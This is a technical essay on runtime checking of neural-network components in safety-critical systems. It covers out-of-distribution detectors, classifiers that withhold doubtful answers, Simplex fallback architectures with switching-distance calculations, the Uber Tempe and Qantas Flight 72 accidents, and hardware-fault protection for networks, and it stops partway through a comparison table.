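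In a second experiment they degraded the test images with five effects, such as fog and noise, each at three strengths. Even the mildest noise made the out-of-distribution detector reject practically every image. It caught all the errors, which affected 32% of the images, but also rejected nearly all of the 68% that the runway detector had got right. Rejecting everything may be reasonable if the camera is broken. With a medium frosted-glass blur, the runway detector was wrong on 39% of the images, and the out-of-distribution detector caught only about a sixth of those errors. The monitor of internal values did no better. So a checker can catch nearly all the errors from one kind of degradation and miss most of them from another that affects the network just as badly. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too great for safety-critical use.

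### Classifiers that withhold doubtful answers

A group around Andrea Bondavalli and Tommaso Zoppi at the University of Florence accepts that classifiers will make mistakes and tries to turn as many of those mistakes as possible into refusals. The rest of the system can be designed to handle a refusal, for example by braking, but it would act on a wrong answer as if it were right. Khokhar and colleagues call the combination of a classifier and its checks a fail-controlled classifier. They describe nine designs, including a timer that rejects answers that arrive too early or too late, and groups of classifiers that vote.

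Two ratios measure how well such a design works. The first is the share of the original errors that it withholds, and the second is the share of withheld answers that were errors. A classifier that withholds every answer scores 100% on the first ratio but is useless because it never gives an answer.

Khokhar and colleagues tested the designs on three tabular datasets and three image datasets. They added unfamiliar inputs to the test data, for example by leaving some types of attack or fault out of the training data but keeping them in the test data. The table shows the results for a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. A "safety wrapper" withholds an answer if the input looks unfamiliar or the confidence is below 0.8.

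| Task | Wrong without wrapper | Wrong with wrapper | Answers withheld | Withheld answers that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | 12.3% | 2.5% | 22.3% | 44% |
| Software errors | 6.2% | 1.4% | 9.2% | 52% |
| Leaks on a metro train | 12.6% | almost 0% | 12.6% | 99% |

The metro result is nearly ideal, but probably for a reason that limits how far it generalises. About 12% of the test data came from a type of leak that was missing from the training data, and the random forest got 12.6% of the answers wrong, so almost all its errors were probably on this unfamiliar leak. In such a case, recognising an unfamiliar input is as good as recognising an error. The input check is also a trained classifier, which normally needs examples of unfamiliar inputs, so it might do less well with a fault that nobody had recorded.

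The trade-off between wrong and withheld answers was worse for image classifiers. Averaged over the three image sets, a confidence threshold on DenseNet, a widely used network, reduced wrong answers to 5.1% but withheld 32.7% of all answers. An input check on the same network withheld only 3.2% but left 18.1% wrong.

The threshold can matter more than the method. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, an earlier paper with the same main title, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues compared a fixed confidence threshold of 0.8 with a threshold adjusted for each classifier to withhold about 15% of its answers on separate data. For the random forest on the network attack data, the fixed threshold caught 0.2% of the errors and the adjusted one caught 68%. On the metro data, the adjusted threshold caught only 9%. Developers therefore cannot assume that a threshold that worked for one model or task will work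 for another.

A classifier outputs an answer for every input, and a checker can withhold that answer. When an obstacle detector misses a person, its list has no entry for that person, so there is no single answer to withhold and the checker has to reject the whole image. The shuttle then has to react as if anything might be in the way.

### False alarms and the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the car's sensors and software had done.

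The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph (about 20 m/s). The software first classified her as a vehicle, then alternated several times between unknown object and vehicle, and finally classified her as a bicycle. Whenever it changed the label, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. It did not detect an impending collision until 1.2 seconds before impact.

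The software then did nothing for one second, a deliberate delay that Uber called action suppression. The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. Uber told the investigators it was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay was supposed to give the software time to confirm the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no warning sounded when it began. The operator had been looking down for most of the last 6 seconds, and phone records show that a television programme was streaming on her phone.

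When the one-second pause ended, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of a crash, so it sounded a warning and planned to slow down gently. The car had been about 22 metres from the woman when the pause began, and it hit her at 39 mph. Braking at 7 m/s² from the start of the pause would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph, ignoring the time that brakes need to reach full force, and would have given her slightly longer to get out of the way.

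An operating-domain check would not have helped, because the car was on an approved route that Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 times, the road was dry and the speed was permitted. A check on the label's consistency over time might have helped. The label had already changed twice by 4.2 seconds before the impact, and 0.3 seconds later the car was still 74 metres away. A car braking at 7 m/s² from 20 m/s stops in about 29 metres. However, slowing down whenever a label was unstable would also have produced false alarms.

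The car also had an independent checker, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians but switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

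After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies, agreed with Volvo on which system would have priority, and left Volvo's braking on. It also removed action suppression and reported no increase in false alarms. But it had lowered its maximum test speed from 45 mph to 25 mph, and a slower car rarely needs to brake hard, so the result does not show that Uber could have removed action suppression at the old speed without more false alarms.

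### Measuring coverage on the network's own errors

For a checker of a learned component, the nearest equivalent of diagnostic coverage is

Coverage = wrong outputs rejected / all wrong outputs

A standard that used this figure would have to require that it be measured on wrong outputs from the network in question. Detecting 99% of unusual images is not equivalent, as the landing study shows, and neither is detecting 99% of another network's errors. The standard would also have to require the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, because any checker can detect every wrong output by rejecting all outputs.

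A checker's coverage depends on how often each condition occurs in the operating domain. The network in the earlier example misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 in dry daylight and 1 in 100 in rain at dusk. Suppose the checker catches 99% of the misses in daylight and 50% in rain. If 1% of encounters take place in rain at dusk, its overall coverage is 74%. If a new timetable raises that share to 20%, coverage falls to 52%, although neither the network nor the checker has changed. A single coverage figure is therefore of little use unless the developers also state the conditions and their proportions.

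Measuring the coverage takes more data when the network makes fewer errors. To show with 95% confidence that a checker misses at most 1% of the network's errors, testers need about 300 separate errors, and the checker must catch every one. Twenty images of the same person behind the same umbrella count as one error. If the network misses 1 obstacle in 10,000, collecting 300 errors takes 3 million obstacles. A fleet of 1,000 shuttles that each meet 20 obstacles an hour and drive 10 hours a day would pass that many in 15 days. Finding the errors would take much longer, because the network's records contain no entry for a pedestrian it missed, so people would have to review the recordings or compare them with data from better sensors. Since a retrained network makes different mistakes, the developers would need another 300 errors after each retraining.

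## Switching control to a simpler, verified fallback

When a checker rejects the network's output, the fallback has to take over while it can still prevent an accident. If the fallback is a program that only brakes, and it takes over when a shuttle travelling at 15 m/s is 10 metres from a wall, the shuttle will hit the wall even if the program works perfectly.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) write in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* that its original purpose was to try out new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems without endangering them. Sha set out the general principle in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the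 system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

*Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a University of Illinois slide set based on Sha's slides, shows the architecture's three parts: a complex subsystem that performs well but is less reliable, a simple and highly reliable fallback that performs less well, and a decision module that checks for safety and switches between them. On the shuttle, the complex subsystem is the network with its planner, and the fallback is the braking program.

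A simple example is a fast sorting program that nobody has verified. A short checker can test whether its output is in order and contains the same items as the original list. If the output fails the test or arrives late, a slow but proven program sorts the original list instead. The final result is therefore always correct, even if the fast program has bugs.

A vehicle is harder to protect because it cannot return to where it was a second ago and try again. The decision module therefore has to determine whether the shuttle is safe now and whether the fallback could still prevent an accident.

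### Recoverable states and the switching rule

A system's state is the set of numbers that determine what can happen next. For the shuttle, these are mainly its speed v and the distance d to the nearest obstacle in its path. The recoverable set contains every state from which the fallback can keep the system safe from then on. At 15 m/s and 10 metres from a wall, the shuttle has not yet hit anything, but its state is no longer recoverable.

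If the fallback brakes at a, the shuttle needs v²/(2a) to stop. With a stationary obstacle, the recoverable set is therefore

d ≥ v²/(2a)

At 15 m/s and 5 m/s², the limit is 22.5 metres. The decision module cannot wait that long, however. Suppose it makes a decision every 0.1 seconds and the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to respond. If it leaves the network in control, the shuttle may travel at full speed for 0.3 seconds before the brakes can act. The switching rule is therefore to leave the complex controller in control only if every state it could reach before the fallback takes effect is recoverable. With a total delay L, this becomes

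d ≥ vL + v²/(2a) = 4.5 + 22.5 = 27 metres

Suppose the obstacle is 27.5 metres away at one decision, so the network stays in control. At the next decision it is 26 metres away, and the module switches. The shuttle travels another 3 metres before the brakes respond and 22.5 metres while braking, so it stops half a metre short of the obstacle.

The same reasoning works for any system that starts in a recoverable state. At each decision, either the complex controller keeps control for a period in which it cannot take the system out of the recoverable set, or a fallback takes over and keeps the system there. The system therefore stays recoverable regardless of the quality of the network.

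It does depend on the numbers in the rule. The 27-metre distance is based on exact measurements, a dry road, a stationary obstacle and no acceleration during the delay. If the network could accelerate the shuttle at 1 m/s² during the 0.3-second delay, the distance would be nearly 28 metres. The table shows the effect of other changes.

| Change | Switching distance |
|---|---|
| None | 27.0 m |
| Measured distance may be 1 m too long | 28.0 m |
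| True speed may be 3% above the measured speed | 28.5 m |
| Delay of 0.5 s instead of 0.3 s | 30.0 m |
| Obstacle approaches at 1.5 m/s | 32.0 m |
| Wet road, braking at 3 m/s² | 42.0 m |
| All five together | 57.0 m |

The combined increase is 30 metres, although the separate increases add up to only 25.5. On a wet road, for example, the shuttle takes longer to stop, so an approaching pedestrian has more time to come closer.

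If the shuttle's sensors can reliably detect obstacles only within a distance D, the designers have to limit its speed instead. Solving the rule for v gives

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

With D = 27 metres, the limit is 15 m/s, and with D = 20 metres it is 12.7 m/s.

### Filtering instead of switching

A filter changes each of the network's commands only as far as safety requires, whereas a switch replaces them all at once. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) examines such a filter for aircraft controlled by a neural network.

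The filter relies on a control barrier function h, which designers construct to be zero or positive in the states where the system must stay and negative elsewhere. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. The value of h may fall, but it must fall more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it must not fall at all. A system that starts with h at or above zero therefore never crosses the boundary. The designers also have to show that some available command always satisfies the condition.

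For the shuttle, h can be the distance to spare if it braked fully now, d − v²/(2a). Let u be the commanded acceleration, which is negative for braking. The spare distance then changes at the rate −v − vu/a, and the condition becomes

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

Suppose γ is 1 per second and the shuttle is travelling at 15 m/s, and ignore the delay. When the obstacle is 52.5 metres away, the filter allows acceleration of up to 5 m/s². At 37.5 metres it no longer allows any acceleration. At 30 metres the shuttle must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 22.5 metres it must brake at the full 5 m/s². The filter chooses the permitted command closest to the network's. Finding that command is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve many times a second.

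Passengers would probably prefer this to a sudden full stop, but the filter also intervenes earlier. With γ at 5 per second, it would allow acceleration until 25.5 metres and require full braking 3 metres later, so it would act almost like a switch.

The filter is harder to design when several constraints apply at once. If a van is following closely, one barrier function may require hard braking while another rules it out. Rowanhill and colleagues therefore require mathematical evidence that all the barrier functions can be satisfied together. They also require reviewed models of the vehicle and its disturbances, known delays, and simulations of unusual cases.

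They aim to certify such an aircraft under the US military's airworthiness handbook. For two of the criteria they examined, verifying the network itself would be impractical, so they argue from the properties of the filter instead. They acknowledge that for one of these criteria, on software's contribution to hazards, the argument covers only hazards that the filter's constraints exclude. The paper offers a structure for the argument but no test results.

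### A machine-checked proof of the switching logic

Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center proved the general Simplex argument in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*. They used PVS, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, and modelled the system as a hybrid program, which combines continuous motion with discrete decisions. They treated the complex controller as a black box, so the proof also holds when that controller is a neural network.

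Let S be the safety property, such as "no collision". M is the condition under which the complex controller may stay in control, and the monitor checks it at least once every τ seconds. G is a condition that must hold at handover. On the shuttle, M would be the 27-metre rule and G would state that the fallback can still stop in time. The theorem guarantees that S always holds if the designers can prove the following:

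1. At the start, S holds, and so does M or G.
2. While the complex controller runs under the monitor, S continues to hold, and G holds whenever M does not.
3. If the fallback starts when G holds, S continues to hold however long the fallback runs.

Slagel and colleagues applied the theorem to three examples with drones. In one, a drone and an intruder fly towards each other, and the fallback moves the drone sideways. To keep a separation D, the drone must start this manoeuvre while the gap is still at least

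D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A))

V is the maximum speed of either aircraft and A is the sideways acceleration. The square root is the time the drone needs to move sideways by D, and 2V is the fastest the gap can close. With a separation of 10 metres, a maximum speed of 15 m/s, an acceleration of 5 m/s² and a check every 0.3 seconds, the gap must be at least 79 metres.

In another example, one drone follows another and slows down if it gets too close. While working on the proof, Slagel and colleagues discovered that the time between checks must not exceed the time the follower takes to slow from its maximum to its minimum speed. Testers who always checked more often than that would not have noticed this requirement. The third example keeps a fixed-wing drone inside a circular airspace, and the proof determines how wide a warning zone must be for the drone to turn back in time.

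The theorem assumes that the fallback works, that the aircraft moves as the equations describe and that the monitor reads the true state. The examples also assume maximum speeds, so the theorem no longer applies to a drone if a tailwind pushes it beyond its assumed maximum. Slagel and colleagues do not address the practical difficulties of using such a system in industry.

### Tests on a pendulum and a rover

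Nesti and colleagues built Simplex systems for two physical machines. They wanted to protect the fallback from the network's wrong outputs and also from the software the network runs on. That software is usually a large operating system such as Linux, with libraries that attackers can exploit and response times that vary. The researchers therefore used a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated parts, and put the network in one part and the decision module and fallback in the other.

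The first machine was a pendulum that has to balance upright on the end of a rotating arm. A small network with 769 adjustable numbers controlled it, with a conventional linear controller as the fallback. The state x consists of two angles and the speeds at which they change. There is no exact formula for the recoverable set, so Nesti and colleagues approximated it by an ellipsoid that should fit inside it:

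xᵀPx < 1

The matrix P determines the ellipsoid's shape. The left-hand side is an index of instability, equal to 0 at perfect balance. The decision module switched to the fallback when the index reached 1 and back to the network when it fell below 0.1. The gap between the thresholds prevents rapid switching. In one demonstration, a push made the pendulum unstable under the network's control, and the fallback brought it back to balance.

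The decision module did not implement the full switching rule. It checked the current state but did not predict the next one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires the prediction. They left it out because computing time was short and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable set, and they report that the omission never caused a problem. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest control cycle took 3.976 of the 4 milliseconds available. Leaving it out is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but it means that the system relies on a tested margin and has no complete proof.

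The second machine was a wheeled rover with a top speed of about 3 m/s. It drove along a 20-metre course through corridors, and its network steered using lidar. As the rover approached an obstacle, the safety program first limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped it. The researchers set the distance for each step by experiment because the wheels slipped on the floor. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the program issued a stop command within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the program limited the speed near the walls and the rover completed the course.

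The tests show the mechanism working on real machines, but the paper describes individual runs and gives no collision rate. Three of the seven authors have a financial interest in the company that makes the hypervisor.

### A verified obstacle detector

The pendulum's sensors measure its angles directly, but the shuttle has to work out the distance to the nearest obstacle from images or echoes. The network's list of obstacles cannot replace a direct measurement, because it omits any obstacle the network missed.

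*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) therefore gives the decision module its own obstacle detector, which uses lidar and a conventional algorithm. For collision avoidance, the detector has to determine where an obstacle is and how close it is, but not whether it is a pedestrian or a concrete block. It may underestimate an obstacle's distance, but must not overestimate it by more than a fixed margin.

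The lidar sends out beams at fixed angles, one above another. The lowest beam hits the road. The algorithm calculates the slope of the line from each measured point to the point measured by the next beam up. The slope is close to 0° along a flat road and close to 90° up the back of a car. Where it changes by more than 10°, the algorithm marks the start of an obstacle.

Bansal and colleagues proved when the algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle. If two beams hit a vertical surface, the slope goes from 0° on the road to some intermediate value and then to 90°. At least one of these two changes must be 45° or more, so the algorithm always detects the surface. If only one beam hits it, detection depends on the slope between the last point on the road and the point on the surface. The beam angles and the height of the lidar therefore determine how tall an obstacle must be for guaranteed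 detection at each distance. For the 64-beam lidar in a public dataset from the driverless taxi company Waymo, this minimum height was below 50 cm throughout the 75-metre range, so the 50 cm toddler from the earlier example would be tall enough.

The formula above converts the guaranteed detection distance into a speed limit. In their simulation, Bansal and colleagues used a coarser lidar with a nominal range of 100 metres. For the back of a car, 0.75 metres high, they calculated a limit of 17.7 m/s with braking at 7.5 m/s², which implies a guaranteed detection distance of about 21 metres. They assumed a delay of 0.01 seconds, which is too short because their own measurements show that the detector and the program that compares it with the network could together take up to 0.048 seconds. This longer delay would reduce the limit to 17.4 m/s, and waiting for the next lidar scan would reduce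 it further.

The researchers tested the detector on 16 scenes from the Waymo dataset, all in clear weather. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 of the 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision as correctly detected. They inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had missed none. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the detector had split in two. The result is encouraging, but the researchers were judging their own system, and many of the 7,565 cases were the same objects in successive scans.

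In the simulation, the main system was made to fail to detect a stationary car. The outcomes were the same as with immediate braking at starting speeds below the limit, but there were more collisions above it.

The guarantee holds only if every beam that hits a solid object returns a measurable echo, which may not happen in rain or fog, or with very absorbent or transparent surfaces. Haze can reduce a lidar's range by a factor of ten. If it cut the range of the shuttle's lidar from 75 metres to 7.5 metres, the shuttle would have to slow to 7.3 m/s. The obstacle must also be stationary or moving away, so the guarantee does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road. The proof covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. Later steps group the points and filter out noise, and those steps might discard a real obstacle.

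The verified detector overrides the main system only when that system has missed an obstacle. If a deer jumps in front of the car and the main system detects it, the safety program releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer. Bansal and colleagues chose this because hitting the deer may be better than swerving into another car, and the safety program cannot determine which is worse.

### Letting the checker use the network's output

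Perception Simplex can brake for obstacles that are not in the way, such as a car parked close to the shuttle's lane. The checker could avoid this if it had the lane's position, but a learned component usually supplies that. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions under which the checker may use this information.

They draw the software as a diagram whose arrows show which functions depend on which. The checker may use the output of a function that is independent of obstacle detection, meaning that no chain of arrows connects the two in either direction. They classify lane detection as independent. The checker must not use a function on which obstacle detection depends, such as image preprocessing, because a single fault there could make both the network and the checker miss the same obstacle. They leave open whether the checker may use functions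 that depend on obstacle detection, such as the planner, because this would create a loop that their model cannot represent.

Under these conditions, they prove that a fault in obstacle detection alone still cannot cause an accident. The price is a higher risk when lane detection fails at the same time. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault causes an accident directly, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does so if no checker intervenes, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the checker. If both functions have failed, the probability of an accident is f₁ with Perception Simplex and

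f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

with Synergistic Simplex. Suppose the three values are 20%, 90% and 50%. The probability is then 20% with Perception Simplex, 56% with Synergistic Simplex and 92% without a checker.

Bansal and colleagues argue that this does not weaken the guarantee, because a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, much like a car with faulty brakes. The comparison isn't entirely convincing. A lane boundary that is briefly half a metre out may do no harm by itself, but if the network has also missed an obstacle at the edge of the lane, the same error could lead the checker to treat the obstacle as outside the lane.

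They tested the system in a driving simulator, with 10 runs for each combination. In every run the network failed to detect a stationary obstacle in the car's lane or just outside it.

| System | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

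Lane information clearly reduced unnecessary stops. However, Bansal and colleagues assumed correct lane detection throughout, so they did not test their design with incorrect lane detection, when it carries more risk. The same end-to-end network also produced both the lane and obstacle outputs from the same camera and lidar data. A fault in any upstream layers that the two outputs share could reach the checker through the lane output. The rule against using upstream functions is meant to prevent such shared faults.

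Synergistic Simplex also sends information in the other direction, from the checker to the planner. When the checker finds a missed obstacle, it can report the obstacle and request a new path before braking. In a separate simulation with this feedback, the car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs. Sending information in this direction is easier to justify because the checker examines the new path and still brakes if the path is unsafe.

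### When the state estimate is wrong

The main objection to all these proofs is that they start from a state the system has to estimate. If the shuttle's decision module relied on the network's list, the module could follow its rule correctly and the shuttle could still hit the person behind the umbrella.

In *LeanSafeHRC*, Rashid (2026) presents a monitor for robots that work beside people, written in Lean, a language that can both run code and check proofs about it. The monitor classifies the risk from the distance to the person, the robot's speed, the contact force and any emergency signal. It then chooses the mildest permitted response, from continuing to an emergency stop. The proofs show, for example, that the robot never continues as normal when the monitor has classified the situation as dangerous. But they take the distance as given, and Rashid leaves the sensors and the choice of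 safety thresholds to users, so the same theorems would hold with a stopping distance of one centimetre.

Designers can add a margin for error in the estimate if the measurement error has a known limit, such as the 1 metre in the shuttle's table. A margin does not help when the system misses a pedestrian, because the estimate then contains no distance to add it to.

Another reply is to estimate the state without a learned component, as Perception Simplex does. This is the stronger answer for the shuttle, because the lidar algorithm can detect a person behind an umbrella as a solid object without having to recognise a person. The designers still rely on assumptions about beams, surfaces and weather, but engineers can write these down and check some of them while the shuttle is driving, for instance by measuring visibility. They cannot do the same for the assumption that a network's training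 images included enough umbrellas.

The separate estimate must also come from separate equipment. On the rover, the network and the safety program used the same lidar measurements, so a lidar fault could have caused errors in both. Nesti and colleagues recommend an additional check for sensor faults but did not build one. Synergistic Simplex explicitly assumes that no sensor fails.

Some state estimates are hard to obtain without learning. Lidar can detect an object at the kerb, but the size of the recoverable set also depends on whether that object is a litter bin or a child about to run. The designers could assume the worst and slow the shuttle near every roadside object, since at 5 m/s it needs 4 metres to stop, including the 0.3-second delay. Otherwise they have to use a learned prediction, and the proof then holds only when that prediction is right.

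## Two channels compared with each other

The Airbus A320, A330 and A340 each have five duplex flight-control computers (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001, *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft*). An uncommanded movement of the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that tilt the nose up or down, can endanger the aircraft. Each computer therefore contains two physically separate channels with their own processors, memory, power supplies and software. The command channel moves the surfaces, and the monitor channel repeats the calculation and checks the result.

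### From input to response

If both channels use the same sensor, a sensor fault can make them agree on a wrong answer, but separate sensors will give slightly different readings even when everything works. The two Airbus channels collect their data separately, but from the same measuring units.

Each channel then computes its output. According to the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, separate teams wrote the A330's command and monitor software from one specification. Using separate teams protects against a programmer's error but not against an error in the shared specification.

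The outputs must also refer to the same moment. If one of the shuttle's channels uses an image that is 50 milliseconds older, it will place a stationary obstacle 75 cm farther away. The comparator can correct for this by subtracting the distance the shuttle travelled between the two images. Airbus deliberately leaves the clocks of its two channels unsynchronised, so that they sample data at slightly different times, and allows for the resulting differences.

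The comparison has two limits. The channels disagree if their outputs a and b differ by more than a threshold ε for longer than a time T:

|a(t) − b(t)| > ε throughout a period T

Briere and colleagues want these limits "wide" enough that inaccurate sensors and unsynchronised clocks do not disconnect a healthy computer, but "tight" enough that the aircraft can tolerate any undetected error. The engineers judge such errors by their effect on handling and structural loads. With a T of 0.3 seconds, the shuttle would travel another 4.5 metres before reacting.

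If the disagreement persists, either Airbus channel can cut off the computer's outputs, and the computer next in line takes over. The monitor can also fail silently, and nobody would notice until the command channel failed too. The computers therefore test themselves when the aircraft powers up, at least once a day.

Other duplex systems detect faults differently. *Software Dependability Modeling Using An Industry-Standard Architecture Description Language* (Rugina, Feiler and colleagues, 2008) models one pair in which the standby channel follows checkpoints from the active one, and another in which a separate controller watches both. The separate controller can also fail. *A Survey of Linguistic Structures for Application-level Fault-Tolerance* (2015) warns that in systems that run several versions of a program, the program that manages inputs, timing and comparison is "a complex component".

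### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose down at 37,000 feet. The movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously, according to the ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011).

The aircraft had three units that measured, among other things, the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, so the computers push the nose down. For most measurements, the computers used the middle of the three values, which a single wrong value cannot distort much. For the angle of attack, they used the average of sensors 1 and 2, because sensors 2 and 3 sat close together on the right side of the fuselage and could both be wrong in a sideways slip and outvote sensor 1.

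The computers protected this average in two ways. If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value, they kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds. If the deviation lasted more than 1 second, they rejected the unit for the rest of the flight. But when the 1.2 seconds ended, they accepted the next average without comparing the sensors again.

Unit 1 began to send short spikes of 50.6° when the true angle was about 2.3°. No spike lasted long enough for the computers to reject the unit, but one started the 1.2-second period and another was present when it ended. The computer averaged 50.6° and 2.3°, got about 26°, and moved the elevators by 10° to prevent a stall, although the aircraft was not stalling.

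The monitor channel could not prevent this, because it followed the same specification and calculated the same response. The comparison registered a fault only after the dive had begun, and only because the channels had sampled the spikes at different times. Other computers took over, but they used the same algorithm, and less than three minutes later more spikes caused a second, weaker dive.

This was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours, a rate the ATSB considered within the probability permitted for an event this severe. Airbus then redesigned the algorithm so that wrong data from any one unit cannot affect it, according to the ATSB's *Safety issue* (2011).

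Intermittent errors could defeat a time limit on the shuttle as well. Suppose the shuttle ignores disagreements shorter than 0.5 seconds. If one channel repeatedly loses a pedestrian for 0.4 seconds and then detects them in a single image, the timer restarts at each detection and never reaches 0.5 seconds. Counting disagreements over the last few seconds would catch this pattern.

### Two copies of one network

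Two computers that run the same written program on the same input should produce identical bits, so comparing their outputs needs no tolerance. The same can be true of a frozen network. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, gave a network one image of a handwritten digit 10,000 times and got exactly the same values each time. Some parallel processors add numbers in a varying order, so rounding changes the last digits. Designers then have to fix the order or allow a tiny difference between the outputs.

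Doran and Reif did not test a pair of identical networks because they expected it to reveal only random hardware errors. Copying software also copies its dormant faults. *A Survey of Linguistic Structures for Application-level Fault-Tolerance* cites the Ariane 5 rocket lost in 1996, whose active and backup guidance units ran the same software and failed for the same reason. Two copies of the shuttle's network both miss the person behind the umbrella, so the benefit of the second copy depends on how often hardware faults change the output.

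Researchers study hardware faults by fault injection, in which they deliberately corrupt a value and compare the result with a correct run. In *Hardware faults that matter* (2022), Qutub, Geissler and colleagues flipped single bits in three widely used object detectors, which stored each number in 32 bits. Flips in the 23 bits that hold the fraction had no relevant effect, so about 72% of random flips would be harmless. A flip in one of the eight exponent bits can be disastrous. If a weight is 0.5, flipping the lowest fraction bit changes it by 0.00000006, while flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

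In the worst cases, one flipped bit created well over 100 phantom objects in an image or erased about 90% of the correct detections. A bit stuck at 1 caused lasting errors in a video sequence, where phantom objects covered up to 83% of the image and up to 64% of the correct detections were missing. Such phantoms could pass a check that looks for sudden changes between images. Qutub and colleagues also cite earlier work on image classifiers that found intermediate values to be 50 times more resilient than weights. A corrupted weight stays in memory and affects every later image, whereas an intermediate value is normally overwritten when the next image is processed.

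These experiments may understate the problem, because real faults often corrupt more than one bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the logic gates of a modern graphics processor, using over three million hours of simulator time. Single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors, and the errors also formed regular patterns across groups of parallel calculations. Researchers often test networks on reprogrammable chips, but according to *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026), the fault rates do not carry over directly to finished chips. Developers who need a dangerous failure rate for IEC 61508 would therefore have to test the shuttle's own network on its own type of processor.

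### Cheaper protection against hardware faults

Hernàndez, Flich and colleagues describe dual-core lockstep, a common form of full duplication, in *SELENE*. Two identical processor cores run the same software a few clock cycles apart. A disturbance that hits both at once affects them at different points in the calculation, so their outputs are likely to differ. Lockstep requires more chip area and power, and it occupies a core that could have done other work. Duplicating a neural network this way takes a lot of computing resources, because the network may need most of the computer's capacity.

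*Safe-NEureka* (2026) presents a chip design for satellites that splits its existing calculation units into two halves. In critical phases, both halves do the same work at slightly different times. Otherwise, they share the work to go faster. In simulated faults, the redundant mode reduced faulty runs by 96%, and the whole design needed only 15% more area. Reusing the existing units saves area but makes the redundant mode slower. That might be acceptable for the shuttle at 5 m/s but not at 15 m/s, when it has less time to react.

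Protecting only the stored weights takes even fewer resources. *SANAI* (2026) stores check bits in the weights themselves, so the chip can detect a change without a second copy. In tests with 70,192 injected faults per design, the method caught every flip in the second-highest bit of an 8-bit weight and half of those in the next bit down. It had a blind spot at the highest bit, which holds the sign. Flipping that bit can change a weight of 50 to −78, the largest change a single flip can cause. Another setting removed the blind spot but halved the detection rate in the next two bits. An average detection rate over all bits would not show this weakness.

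A simple check for infinite or undefined numbers also catches some faults with almost no overhead. For the remaining faults, *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) proposes a smaller, less precise processor that checks only for large deviations in what the main one detects. It would ignore a box that is off by a few pixels but should detect the loss of 90% of the objects. Because its outputs are no longer identical to the main processor's, this design needs rules for what counts as agreement.

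### Two different networks

Comparing the answers of two different networks can reveal some of the mistakes each has learned. Doran and Reif tested several pairs of networks on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and accepted an answer only if both networks gave it. The table is calculated from their results for two of these pairs. The mixed pair combines a convolutional network, which applies small filters across the image, with a simpler, fully connected one.

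| Result per 10,000 images | Mixed pair | Two convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 9,823 | 9,946 |
| Disagree, one right | 152 | 27 |
| Disagree, both wrong | 6 | 3 |
| Agree on the same wrong digit | 19 | 24 |

The convolutional network in the mixed pair made 42 mistakes on its own. Comparing it with the simpler network reduced the accepted mistakes to 19 but left 158 images undecided. Both networks were wrong on 25 images, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their mistakes were independent.

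Disagreement is far more common in object detection. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) tested all 21 pairs of seven detectors on images from a driving simulator. Their figures are per-image averages that include phantom objects as well as real ones.

| Pair | Both right | One right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|
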